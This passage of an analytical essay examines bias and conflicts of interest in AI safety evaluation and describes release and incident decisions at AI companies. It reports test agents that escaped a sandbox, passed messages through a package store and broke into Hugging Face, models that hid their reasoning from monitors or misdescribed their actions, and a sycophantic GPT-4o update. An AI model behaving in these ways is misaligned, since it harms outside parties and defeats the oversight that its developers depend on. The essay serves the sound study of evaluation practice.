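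OpenAI's exit agreements extended this pressure to people who had already left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, which by his account meant giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company then dropped it and released former employees from most of these promises.

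An unenforced threat can still keep people quiet. Former employees are among the few outsiders who know how a company makes its safety decisions, so the agreements may have kept some criticism from becoming public. Nobody can tell how much, because a former employee silenced by an agreement looks the same as one who had no complaint.

### Careers and convictions

People also move between AI companies and the organisations that assess them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano had led alignment research there, and was later a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before becoming head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Such moves are expected in a small field, and an evaluator with no experience inside an AI company might be much easier to fool. But an evaluator who may later want a job at a company has a reason not to offend it.

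Governments have a similar problem. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a "revolving door", with former policymakers going on to advise or work for major AI companies. It also describes many cases of public officials owning equity in companies they regulate.

Bosten and Kleinberg use a definition of conflict of interest that includes any loyalty, concern or emotion that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable, so a conflict need not involve money. An employee who thinks her company is the most likely to develop AI safely may find it painful to conclude that its new model is dangerous. An evaluator whose friends all expect AI to cause a catastrophe may find it awkward to report that a model is harmless, and she could win their admiration by discovering a threat.

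Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows how one person can hold these convictions together. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published his reasons in November 2025. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor any other developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligent AI safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined anyway, to work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, because he thought he could do more good there.

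His reasoning is coherent, since someone can consider an industry dangerous and still think it would be worse without him. But a person with a good job offer would want to reach that conclusion, and readers cannot tell from the argument alone how much that influenced him. He wrote down his criticisms before he started, which makes later checks easier. If he becomes more favourable to Anthropic, anyone can ask which new evidence changed his mind. Few evaluators have a public record like this, but a company could ask each of them to write a private one on their first day.

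### Paying evaluators in cash

One possible reform is to pay safety evaluators entirely in cash, so that a release doesn't increase their wealth. Anthropic bans financial interests for external reviewers. To extend that ban to internal evaluators, it would have to change how it pays some of its staff.

People who favour equity can reply that shareholders have good reason to fear a disaster, since it could make their shares worthless. The trouble is that a shareholder can lose no more than her shares, while most of the harm would fall on other people. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster that wipes out the company, and *g* the proportional rise in the share price if the release goes well. If waiting would leave the price unchanged, releasing the model makes her richer on average whenever:

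(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) > 1

If a successful release would raise the price by 10%, this holds for any *p* below about 9%. Her shares would give her a reason to support a release with a 5% chance of disaster, which almost anyone outside the company would consider far too high. The bigger the expected gain, the more risk she would tolerate. She presumably cares about things besides money, including her own survival, but she would care about them just as much on a salary.

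When a company's share price is rising quickly, evaluators paid only in cash could earn much less than the engineers whose work they check, and the best of them may leave for engineering jobs. The company could offer evaluators a higher salary. It could also let them keep share grants from earlier jobs at the company, but require them to sell the shares at the next share sale and put the money into a broad fund.

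A more fundamental objection is that paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would not make them neutral. The agents on a flat fee were biased too, and a salaried evaluator may still be influenced by her colleagues, her manager and her wish to keep her job. Lower pay could also change who applies. People who turn down equity to work on safety are likely to have strong beliefs about the dangers of AI, and may belong to a community that shares them. In signal detection terms, a team of such people might have a lower cut-off for reporting danger than their company had agreed on.

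This objection is right about neutrality, but financial interests and convictions may still need different treatment. A company can measure a shareholding and get rid of it quickly. It cannot remove a conviction, and should not always want to, because someone may have become worried about AI by studying it carefully. Hiring both optimists and pessimists might help, as long as they have to explain their disagreements to each other. Averaging their scores would work only if their biases were equal and opposite.

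Paying evaluators in cash rather than equity therefore seems worthwhile, mainly because it removes one clear pressure at a fairly low cost. No one has tested it at an AI company. It would not change the incentives of the executives who make the final decision, and they typically own far more shares than any evaluator.

### Whether disclosure helps

Many institutions only ask people to declare conflicts of interest, and don't forbid or remove them. Bosten and Kleinberg recommend such declarations for natural language processing, whose main scholarly association did not require a conflict-of-interest statement from authors. They think a simple statement or checkbox on submission would help considerably.

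Researchers often fail to declare their industry ties even where journals require it. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample of social media research, 49% of articles had ties that the journals' rules covered, but a reader could identify a link to industry in only 20%. Of the articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. About a third of the academic editors had such ties too, and none of these appeared in the published articles. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes an article calling for evidence-based AI regulation that did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was Meta's vice-president of AI research.

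Even complete disclosure of a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed this in a 2005 experiment in which participants guessed the value of jars of coins they had seen briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars up close sent the guessers suggestions. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this arrangement, and about $24 when they did.

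The guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. They guessed less accurately and earned less than people who had received no warning, while the advisers earned more. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or feel free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. Cain examined these processes further in a doctoral dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure. Critics of American audit reform had raised the same concern in 2002. According to Martin's summary of their article, they argued that investors cannot accurately allow for an auditor's declared conflict, and that declaring it could make the auditor more biased.

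The coin-jar experiment was an unusual test because the guessers had almost no other information and could not check their adviser's reputation. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors give less weight to trials funded by drug companies, as disclosure is meant to encourage. She estimates that if everyone discounted sponsored results properly, regulators would approve about 10% fewer psychiatric drugs. Readers of a medical journal can also compare several trials of a drug. An executive who receives one evaluator's report on an unreleased model is closer to the guessers' position.

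Later experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. People trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict, but felt more obliged to follow the advice because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. Sah and Loewenstein also found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often avoided them when they could.

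If an evaluator tells a release meeting that she owns $2 million of shares, colleagues may be more reluctant to question her findings, since any question could sound like an accusation. It would be better if the legal department circulated a list of everyone's holdings beforehand and the others wrote down their views before the discussion. The list would be more useful still if an evaluator could then sell her shares or hand the evaluation to a colleague who has none.

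## Testimony and case records from AI companies

Nobody has repeated the auditor and adviser experiments inside an AI company. The evidence from these companies is testimony, mostly from staff who spoke to journalists or resigned in public, and records of a few decisions that companies or governments have described in detail. The testimony is fairly good evidence of what people felt, and the case records are better evidence of what they did, although the companies and their opponents had their own interests in writing those records.

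### Stress and resignations

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that independently tests new models, were on sick leave for stress and receiving counselling. SBS News' Korean summary of the article, *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박*, attributes their exhaustion partly to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and partly to worry about how fast the technology was advancing. An employee of Google DeepMind said that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission, and that many people were quitting or taking sick leave. In Kommersant's Russian report, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a former AISI employee also blamed the working culture, saying that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can make a workplace very stressful and sometimes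 toxic.

Four people told the Financial Times that test deadlines were affecting staff, according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary. A manager can lengthen a schedule, but testers may still worry about the technology. Short deadlines harm testing however the testers feel, because they can run fewer tests and read fewer logs. Kommersant adds that when experienced people are away, fewer are left to catch what the automated tests miss.

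Stress could therefore worsen an institute's judgment without biasing anyone who works there. This is an inference, because the accounts describe exhausted people and crowded timetables but no specific case in which these led someone to misread a test.

The Financial Times counted more than a dozen senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over two years while voicing safety concerns. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 to study poetry. He wrote to colleagues that the world was in danger and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to act on one's values. Hieu Pham left OpenAI the same year, returned to Vietnam and wrote about the damage such work does to mental health.

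Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he told the BBC that there was "a strong chance" AI would end humanity in the near term if its development did not slow soon. He also said that the people still working there were frightened.

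Several outlets summarised a 24 November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources described tests in which the models were difficult and at times impossible to control. Some employees thought the problems could still be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety and no longer understood how serious the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

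OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

These accounts do not establish how common such fears are. Contented employees rarely resign in public or call a reporter, and two dozen sources are a small fraction of the workforce at companies with thousands of employees. Employees outside the final meetings may also be poorly placed to predict whether executives will choose profit, so their descriptions of what they saw in tests deserve more weight than their fears about executives' motives.

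### Whether the fear is justified

The simplest explanation for staff members' fear is that they have seen something frightening in their work. OpenAI has confirmed that its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fear of such models is an integral emotion, meaning that it arises from the subject of the decision itself, and it may be a reasonable response to the evidence.

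Reports of who is alarmed and when attitudes changed offer some support for this. A former AISI researcher told the Financial Times that specialists in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry were especially alarmed, because models could now find flaws in code that people had missed and generate viruses that do not occur in nature. If the fear is a response to evidence, these specialists should feel it most. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories had begun to change in June, when internal tests showed more persistent and capable models. The support is modest, because Curran was giving his own impression of people he knew, and specialists in any field may overrate its dangers.

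Money is a poor explanation for the employees' alarm, because many of them own shares that would probably lose value if training were halted. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price on the morning Axios published its article, according to IBTimes UK, though nothing shows that the article caused the fall. Employees who call for a halt may still want the respect of colleagues who share their fears.

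Fear can also be both justified and excessive. A researcher may be right that a model deceives its monitors and still put the chance of human extinction far too high. Nobody can check Coxon's "strong chance" against a record of similar events, but anyone with access to a model and its logs could test the claim that it hides its reasoning. Inc. Russia, a business news site, points out that outsiders mostly lack that access. Giving them access would settle more than any study of the employees' feelings.

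### Amodei on grief and anger

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly linked his views on AI to his father's death in 2006 after a long illness. Amodei was a graduate student in physics at the time and then moved into biology. Within about four years of the death, a new treatment had made the disease mostly curable. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Amodei said he gets very angry when people call him a "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in disaster and wants to hold it back. He said that his father had died because a cure came a few years too late, and that he therefore understood the benefits of the technology.

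That statement is about motive, and it is hard to infer any particular decision from it. The story about his father is a reason for impatience with delay, but in September 2026 Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The two positions are compatible, since a person can believe that delay causes deaths and that haste could cause more.

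The findings on bereaved chief executives don't apply to Amodei, because they concern the first few years after a death and his father died long before Anthropic existed. An interview is also an attempt to persuade, and Amodei was answering critics. His anger does not show that he has misjudged a model. His argument doesn't depend on the anger either, since anyone can try to estimate how many people would die because of a year's delay in medical research and compare that with the risk of going faster.

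### Judging a decision by its result

People who study case records face a different problem, outcome bias, which is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate medical decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate on a patient with a known chance of dying. Everyone received the same facts about the choice, but some read that the patient had survived and others that he had died. People rated the decision as worse when the patient died, even though those the researchers asked agreed that the outcome should not affect their ratings.

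Almost every detailed record from an AI company begins with something going wrong, after which an investigator works backwards and finds the warning that somebody dismissed. Suppose a security team receives 50 similar warnings in a year, lets the tests continue each time, and one test ends in a break-in. That decision looks reckless on its own. If the other 49 warnings were equally alarming and came to nothing, the team may have been taking a sensible risk, or it may just have been lucky the other 49 times.

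A fairer method is to ask what the staff knew, how likely harm was on that evidence, and what waiting would have cost. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a test and *H* the harm if it goes on and something goes wrong. If stopping would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is greater than:

*C* / *H*

In an invented example where stopping a test costs $50,000 and a break-in would do $20 million of damage, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.25%. Someone who was 99% sure that the warning was harmless still saw a 1% chance of a break-in, so they should have stopped the test, even if it would have ended without incident. This calculation lets reviewers judge a decision separately from how it turned out.

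### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company came to approve the update.

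The problem began in training. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

Before release, OpenAI put the update through automated tests, conversations with expert testers, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The expert testers did not name it either, but some were more worried about changes in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour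 "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. It later described the release as "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the user trial more weight than the testers' concerns.

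The decision was weak given what OpenAI already knew, because its two favourable results were less independent than they appeared. Training had rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, and the user trial also included thumbs-up ratings among its measures, so a model that had learned to please people would do well there. The trial was a reasonable way to find out whether people liked the update, but it was poorly suited to detecting whether they liked it for bad reasons. The testers' unease was one of the few signals from a different source.

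The decision seems best explained by the lack of a test for sycophancy and of a rule for how much a tester's unease should count against good figures. Even the existing tests for problems such as deception were mostly used to track progress and did not block a release. Commercial interest may have contributed, since a model that users like is good for business. OpenAI mentions no deadline. It also does not say who made the decision, so we cannot tell from the record whether someone was defending a favourite project.

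It is also unclear how strong the warning was, because OpenAI does not report how many testers were uneasy, or whether testers had felt the same about any of the five major updates to GPT-4o that it had already released. To see why the number matters, suppose ten testers try each update independently, and each has a 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a good update and a 40% chance about a faulty one. The table shows what would happen if the company blocked an update whenever enough of them complained.

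| Complaints needed to block | Faulty updates blocked | Good updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 65% |
| 3 | 83% | 7% |

One uneasy tester out of ten would have been normal even for a good update, but three or more would have been a serious warning. A company that records every tester's opinion before each release could make its own version of this table.

After the failure, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and a user trial looked good. It also promised new tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and public notice of even subtle updates. These changes fit the causes that OpenAI identified, but giving testers' impressions more weight also gives their bad moods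 more influence over release decisions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and was relying on an isolated environment to contain them. Copies of the models, working as agents that acted on their own over many steps, got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test.

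OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates on which people noticed the agents using an internal store of software packages as a message board. They first noticed this weeks before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No wider response followed |
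| 27 June | A security alert that they traced to agents in a hacking test | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Agents in administrator-level control of the package store | Took the store offline, blocked known weaknesses, then resumed tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the tests and alerted Hugging Face |

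The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, so about a week passed before OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests. The question staff asked on 17 July suggests they still thought of the company as a possible victim.

OpenAI says it set its controls according to its understanding of the threat at the time. Some tests needed software packages, so it gave agents a controlled way to obtain them. OpenAI also concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair defence for the May sighting if it looked like one odd event among thousands, but a weaker one for 27 June. By then the responders had traced the activity to a test and understood that its agents were using the package store both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Someone could have objected to continuing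 that test without knowing what would happen in July.

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. In a hacking test, strange network activity can look like evidence that the test is working, and the staff may have treated it that way out of professional habit. They may also have had no instruction on what should stop a run. A written rule to end the test whenever an agent acted outside its permitted area would have spared them the judgement, but it would also have caused some unnecessary stops.

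Missing information better explains the decision to resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate the message board or its significance. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and did not realise that they also had to deal with agents passing discoveries to one another. One team had seen the board in May and the responders had seen it in June, but the information had not reached the people who needed it.

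The technical report contains no mention of fear, anger, ambition or fatigue among the staff, and no evidence that a release date influenced them. A company's own engineers and advisers would be unlikely to include such things in an incident report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review does not supply the missing evidence about the decisions of May, June and early July. Interviews with the people on call would probably reveal more than further study of the agents' logs.

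### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai reports that it sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. It also tried to use outside tools when that could create a safety risk, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

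The model had also improved in one respect, becoming less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described safety decisions as a trade-off and said this gain was not enough. The improvement and the fault may be related. OpenAI had warned in its August report on Hugging Face that persistence is useful in a model but can amplify misbehaviour, and an agent that gives up less often has more chances to exceed its instructions.

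OpenAI had immediate commercial reasons to release the model. It had planned to build the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and its annual developer conference, where it had announced products before, was about to begin. It still stopped the release because of its internal tests. This is good evidence that internal tests can lead a company to stop a release it wants to make.

OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o failure also seems to have had some effect. In April 2025 tests for deception rarely blocked a release, but in September 2026 deception was one of the reasons for blocking Astra's. However, Astra failed existing tests, while the trouble with GPT-4o had shown up only in the testers' impressions. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would now block a model with good scores because it "felt" wrong.

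Caution may have been in OpenAI's interest anyway. Alabama had issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident in August, according to Axios, and California issued one in September. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its network controls on 20 September. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend to a judge or a customer. Executives might have reached the same decision out of concern for the public, fear of a lawsuit or obedience to a rule, and a public statement cannot show which of these motives applied.

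The public record also does not show how far the model fell short. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests that it came close, but the reports do not give the score it needed or establish whether OpenAI set the bar before running the tests. If OpenAI set it afterwards, it could have made the bar higher or lower in response to the results. On 18 November, OpenAI described the decision as a delay to bring the model up to its standards, according to Inc. Russia, while some of the September reports had called it a cancellation.

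Outcome bias takes a different form here, because a shelved model has no outcome. If the deception was trivial and the model would have helped millions of people, shelving it was a mistake, but there would be no evidence of the mistake. People may therefore praise the decision just because it was cautious.

### California's allegations

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models, and obstructed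 the investigation. No court has ruled on these claims (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and has cooperated with the Attorney General. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The admissions by Anthropic and Meta support his first point but do not refute the claim about culture, because all three companies could be under the same pressure to move fast.

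The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack, which matters for judging how well its monitoring worked. California writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the company learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public notice but made the connection itself after an alert on its own systems. In either case, staff had known since June that agents in a test were misusing the package store.

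California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected the agent's escape within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI had already tightened its security by then. If the allegation is true, missing information cannot be the main explanation, because OpenAI detected the escape almost immediately, and a rule for stopping the run automatically would have mattered more than anyone's state of mind.

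A preference for growth is harder to prove than a two-hour wait. If OpenAI had such a preference, its mistakes should have been mostly decisions to release models or continue tests. The known mistakes fit that pattern, as OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, let the June test run on and resumed testing in July. But these cases became public because something went wrong afterwards, and an unnecessary halt seldom causes an incident that anyone investigates. A company that was too cautious as often as it was too lax would therefore still look reckless from such a list. The decision on Astra went the other way, though OpenAI was already under investigation at the time.

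The state's largest figure comes from OpenAI, which told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, and the gap is a reason to doubt how open the company has been. The figure has a similar weakness as a measure of carelessness, because it means little without the number of tests, how serious each incident was and how quickly somebody acted. Eighty losses of control would be a very low rate among the millions of recorded runs that OpenAI reviewed after the Hugging Face attack, although a single one was enough to compromise another company's servers.

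A court could obtain evidence that outsiders lack. The most useful would be the messages staff exchanged on 27 June and before the tests resumed on 7 July, and a list of the alerts that did lead OpenAI to stop a test. If staff mentioned a schedule or a launch in those messages, the claim about growth would become much stronger. If the messages show that a tired engineer had seen a dozen similar alerts that week, the better remedy would be more staff and a clearer rule.

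## Rules and techniques that constrain individual judgement

In several of the OpenAI cases, the decision-makers had no clear rule to follow, and some of them may have seen only what they expected to see. A company can hide irrelevant information from its evaluators, write down before a test what will follow from its result, train people to resist bias, or have someone else decide when a colleague is unfit to. The evidence is strongest for hiding information and weakest for replacing an unfit decision-maker.

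### Blinding

Blinding withholds from a judge any information that could sway the judgement but isn't relevant to it. The best measurements of its effect come from medicine. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others judged the same outcome without knowing. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. They had to decide whether a patient counted as improved, which is fairly similar to deciding whether a transcript counts as dangerous.

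Physicists also hide results from themselves. In blind analysis, a computer alters the data so that they don't know what they have found until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). For example, it might add the same secret number to every measurement. The physicists can still look for faulty instruments and discard bad readings, but they cannot tell whether a choice moves the answer towards the one they expect. Once they have settled every choice, the computer removes the number.

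An example from the physicist Richard Feynman shows why this is useful. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later measurements rose only gradually to the correct value. Feynman attributed this to physicists searching harder for mistakes when their figure was far from Millikan's than when it was close.

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis. According to Inside Higher Ed, they worry even about well-meant motives, such as a supervisor's wish to help a student write a strong thesis. An article by Silberzahn and Uhlmann, also in *Nature*, suggests how much room there is for such motives to affect results. They asked 29 research teams to find out from the same data whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant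 link and nine did not. Blind analysis would stop a researcher from choosing a method because of the answer it gives, though it would not have made the teams agree. MacCoun and Perlmutter say that researchers still need to test how well blind analysis works.

Forensic examiners eventually need some of the information that could bias them, so some laboratories release it in stages. A fingerprint examiner first records the details of the mark from the crime scene, then sees the suspect's print, and must document any later change to the first record. The FBI examiners who wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield had found some details in the crime-scene mark only after seeing them in his print.

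Dror and Hampikian (2011) tested whether background information about a case affects how analysts interpret DNA evidence. Two analysts who knew about the accusations in a rape case had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded as a source of mixed DNA. The researchers gave the same data, without the background, to 17 analysts at another laboratory. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive. Different laboratory standards could explain part of the difference. The study tested withholding the information altogether, and there is much less evidence on releasing it in stages.

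### Scoring an AI model blind

Suppose a company wants to know how often a new model acts without permission, and has decided to hold the release if it does so in more than 5% of test runs. A data manager from outside the model's team collects 200 transcripts from the new model, 200 from the previous model and 40 with known answers. She removes the names of models and teams, labels the transcripts with random codes and shuffles them. *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blinding takes at least two people, because whoever blinds the data cannot also analyse it.

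Before they read any of these transcripts, the evaluators write down what counts as an unauthorised action, which transcripts they will exclude and how they will settle disagreements. They practise on old material, and then two of them score each transcript separately. The data manager reveals the codes only when the scores are final. Anyone may run further analyses afterwards if the report labels them as unplanned.

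Suppose the evaluators find unauthorised actions in 14 of the new model's 200 transcripts, or 7%. An evaluator who hoped for a release and knew which transcripts were the new model's could lower the rate to 4.5% by passing five borderline cases. If the source of each transcript were hidden from her, she could not favour the new model this way. If she were lenient with every transcript, she would also make mistakes on the 40 with known answers.

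Fixing the analysis in advance removes another opportunity. Suppose there are five defensible ways to calculate the rate, and each has an independent 20% chance of putting a dangerous model under the limit. Someone who can choose after seeing the results will find at least one favourable method with probability:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Different analyses of the same data usually agree more often than this, so the real figure would be lower but still above 20%.

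Evaluators may recognise a model by its style. The company can check this by asking them to guess which model produced each transcript and seeing whether they do better than chance. Blinding may also hide relevant information, such as which tools the model had, which the data manager could release after the first scoring. Blinding cannot fix a badly chosen test, and the executives who approve a release will always know which model they are approving. Anthropic's policy does not require its evaluators to work blind.

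### Pre-committed thresholds

A pre-committed threshold sets out in writing a test result and its consequence before anyone runs the test. The people who write it do not yet know which result they will want. Their moods could still affect it, but they can take weeks and ask colleagues to review it, whereas an evaluator who is furious on the evening of a test has only that evening to decide. If an executive later wants to ship a model that failed, she has to make an open exception instead of quietly deciding that the result was acceptable.

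In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes a similar effect at Anthropic, where he works on the policy. After the company published a report on its safeguards, staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk, but did not rule any of them out.

The closest thing to a test of this safeguard comes from medical trials, where researchers now publicly register their main outcome before they start. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), cited by MacCoun and Perlmutter, examined 55 large heart-disease trials. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Other things also changed, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration may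 not explain the whole drop.

In signal detection terms, a threshold fixes only the cut-off, so bias can still affect the decision if people have to judge whether a model has crossed it.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be the best-known threshold of this kind in AI. It was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. GovAI explains that from October 2024, an escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation.

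Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make that case and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding public goals.

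Anthropic mainly argues that one company's pause could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. In its announcement, it added that one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous and the political climate had turned against regulation.

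Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason for it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, with little public benefit that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. This is one insider's account, and he was defending a change he had wanted, but it fits the research on motivated reasoning. A rule meant to stop people from giving in to a late desire to release a model can instead give them a reason to misinterpret the test results.

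Karnofsky thinks that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He believes the old policy drove Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which was demanding but turned out to be possible. The later goals were too distant to create similar urgency. The new roadmap has had at least one success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met a goal for testing its safeguards in October 2026, nearly three months early, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

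The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, but he gave it credit for admitting this before it had to act on those promises. In his view, public anger at broken commitments enforced the old policy, and goals that a company can miss without breaking its word will not have the same force. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a commitment is worth little if the company can change it at any time. Another objected to calling the policy a living document. This critic wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, and had made career decisions on the understanding that it would pause if the danger became too great. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of such promises.

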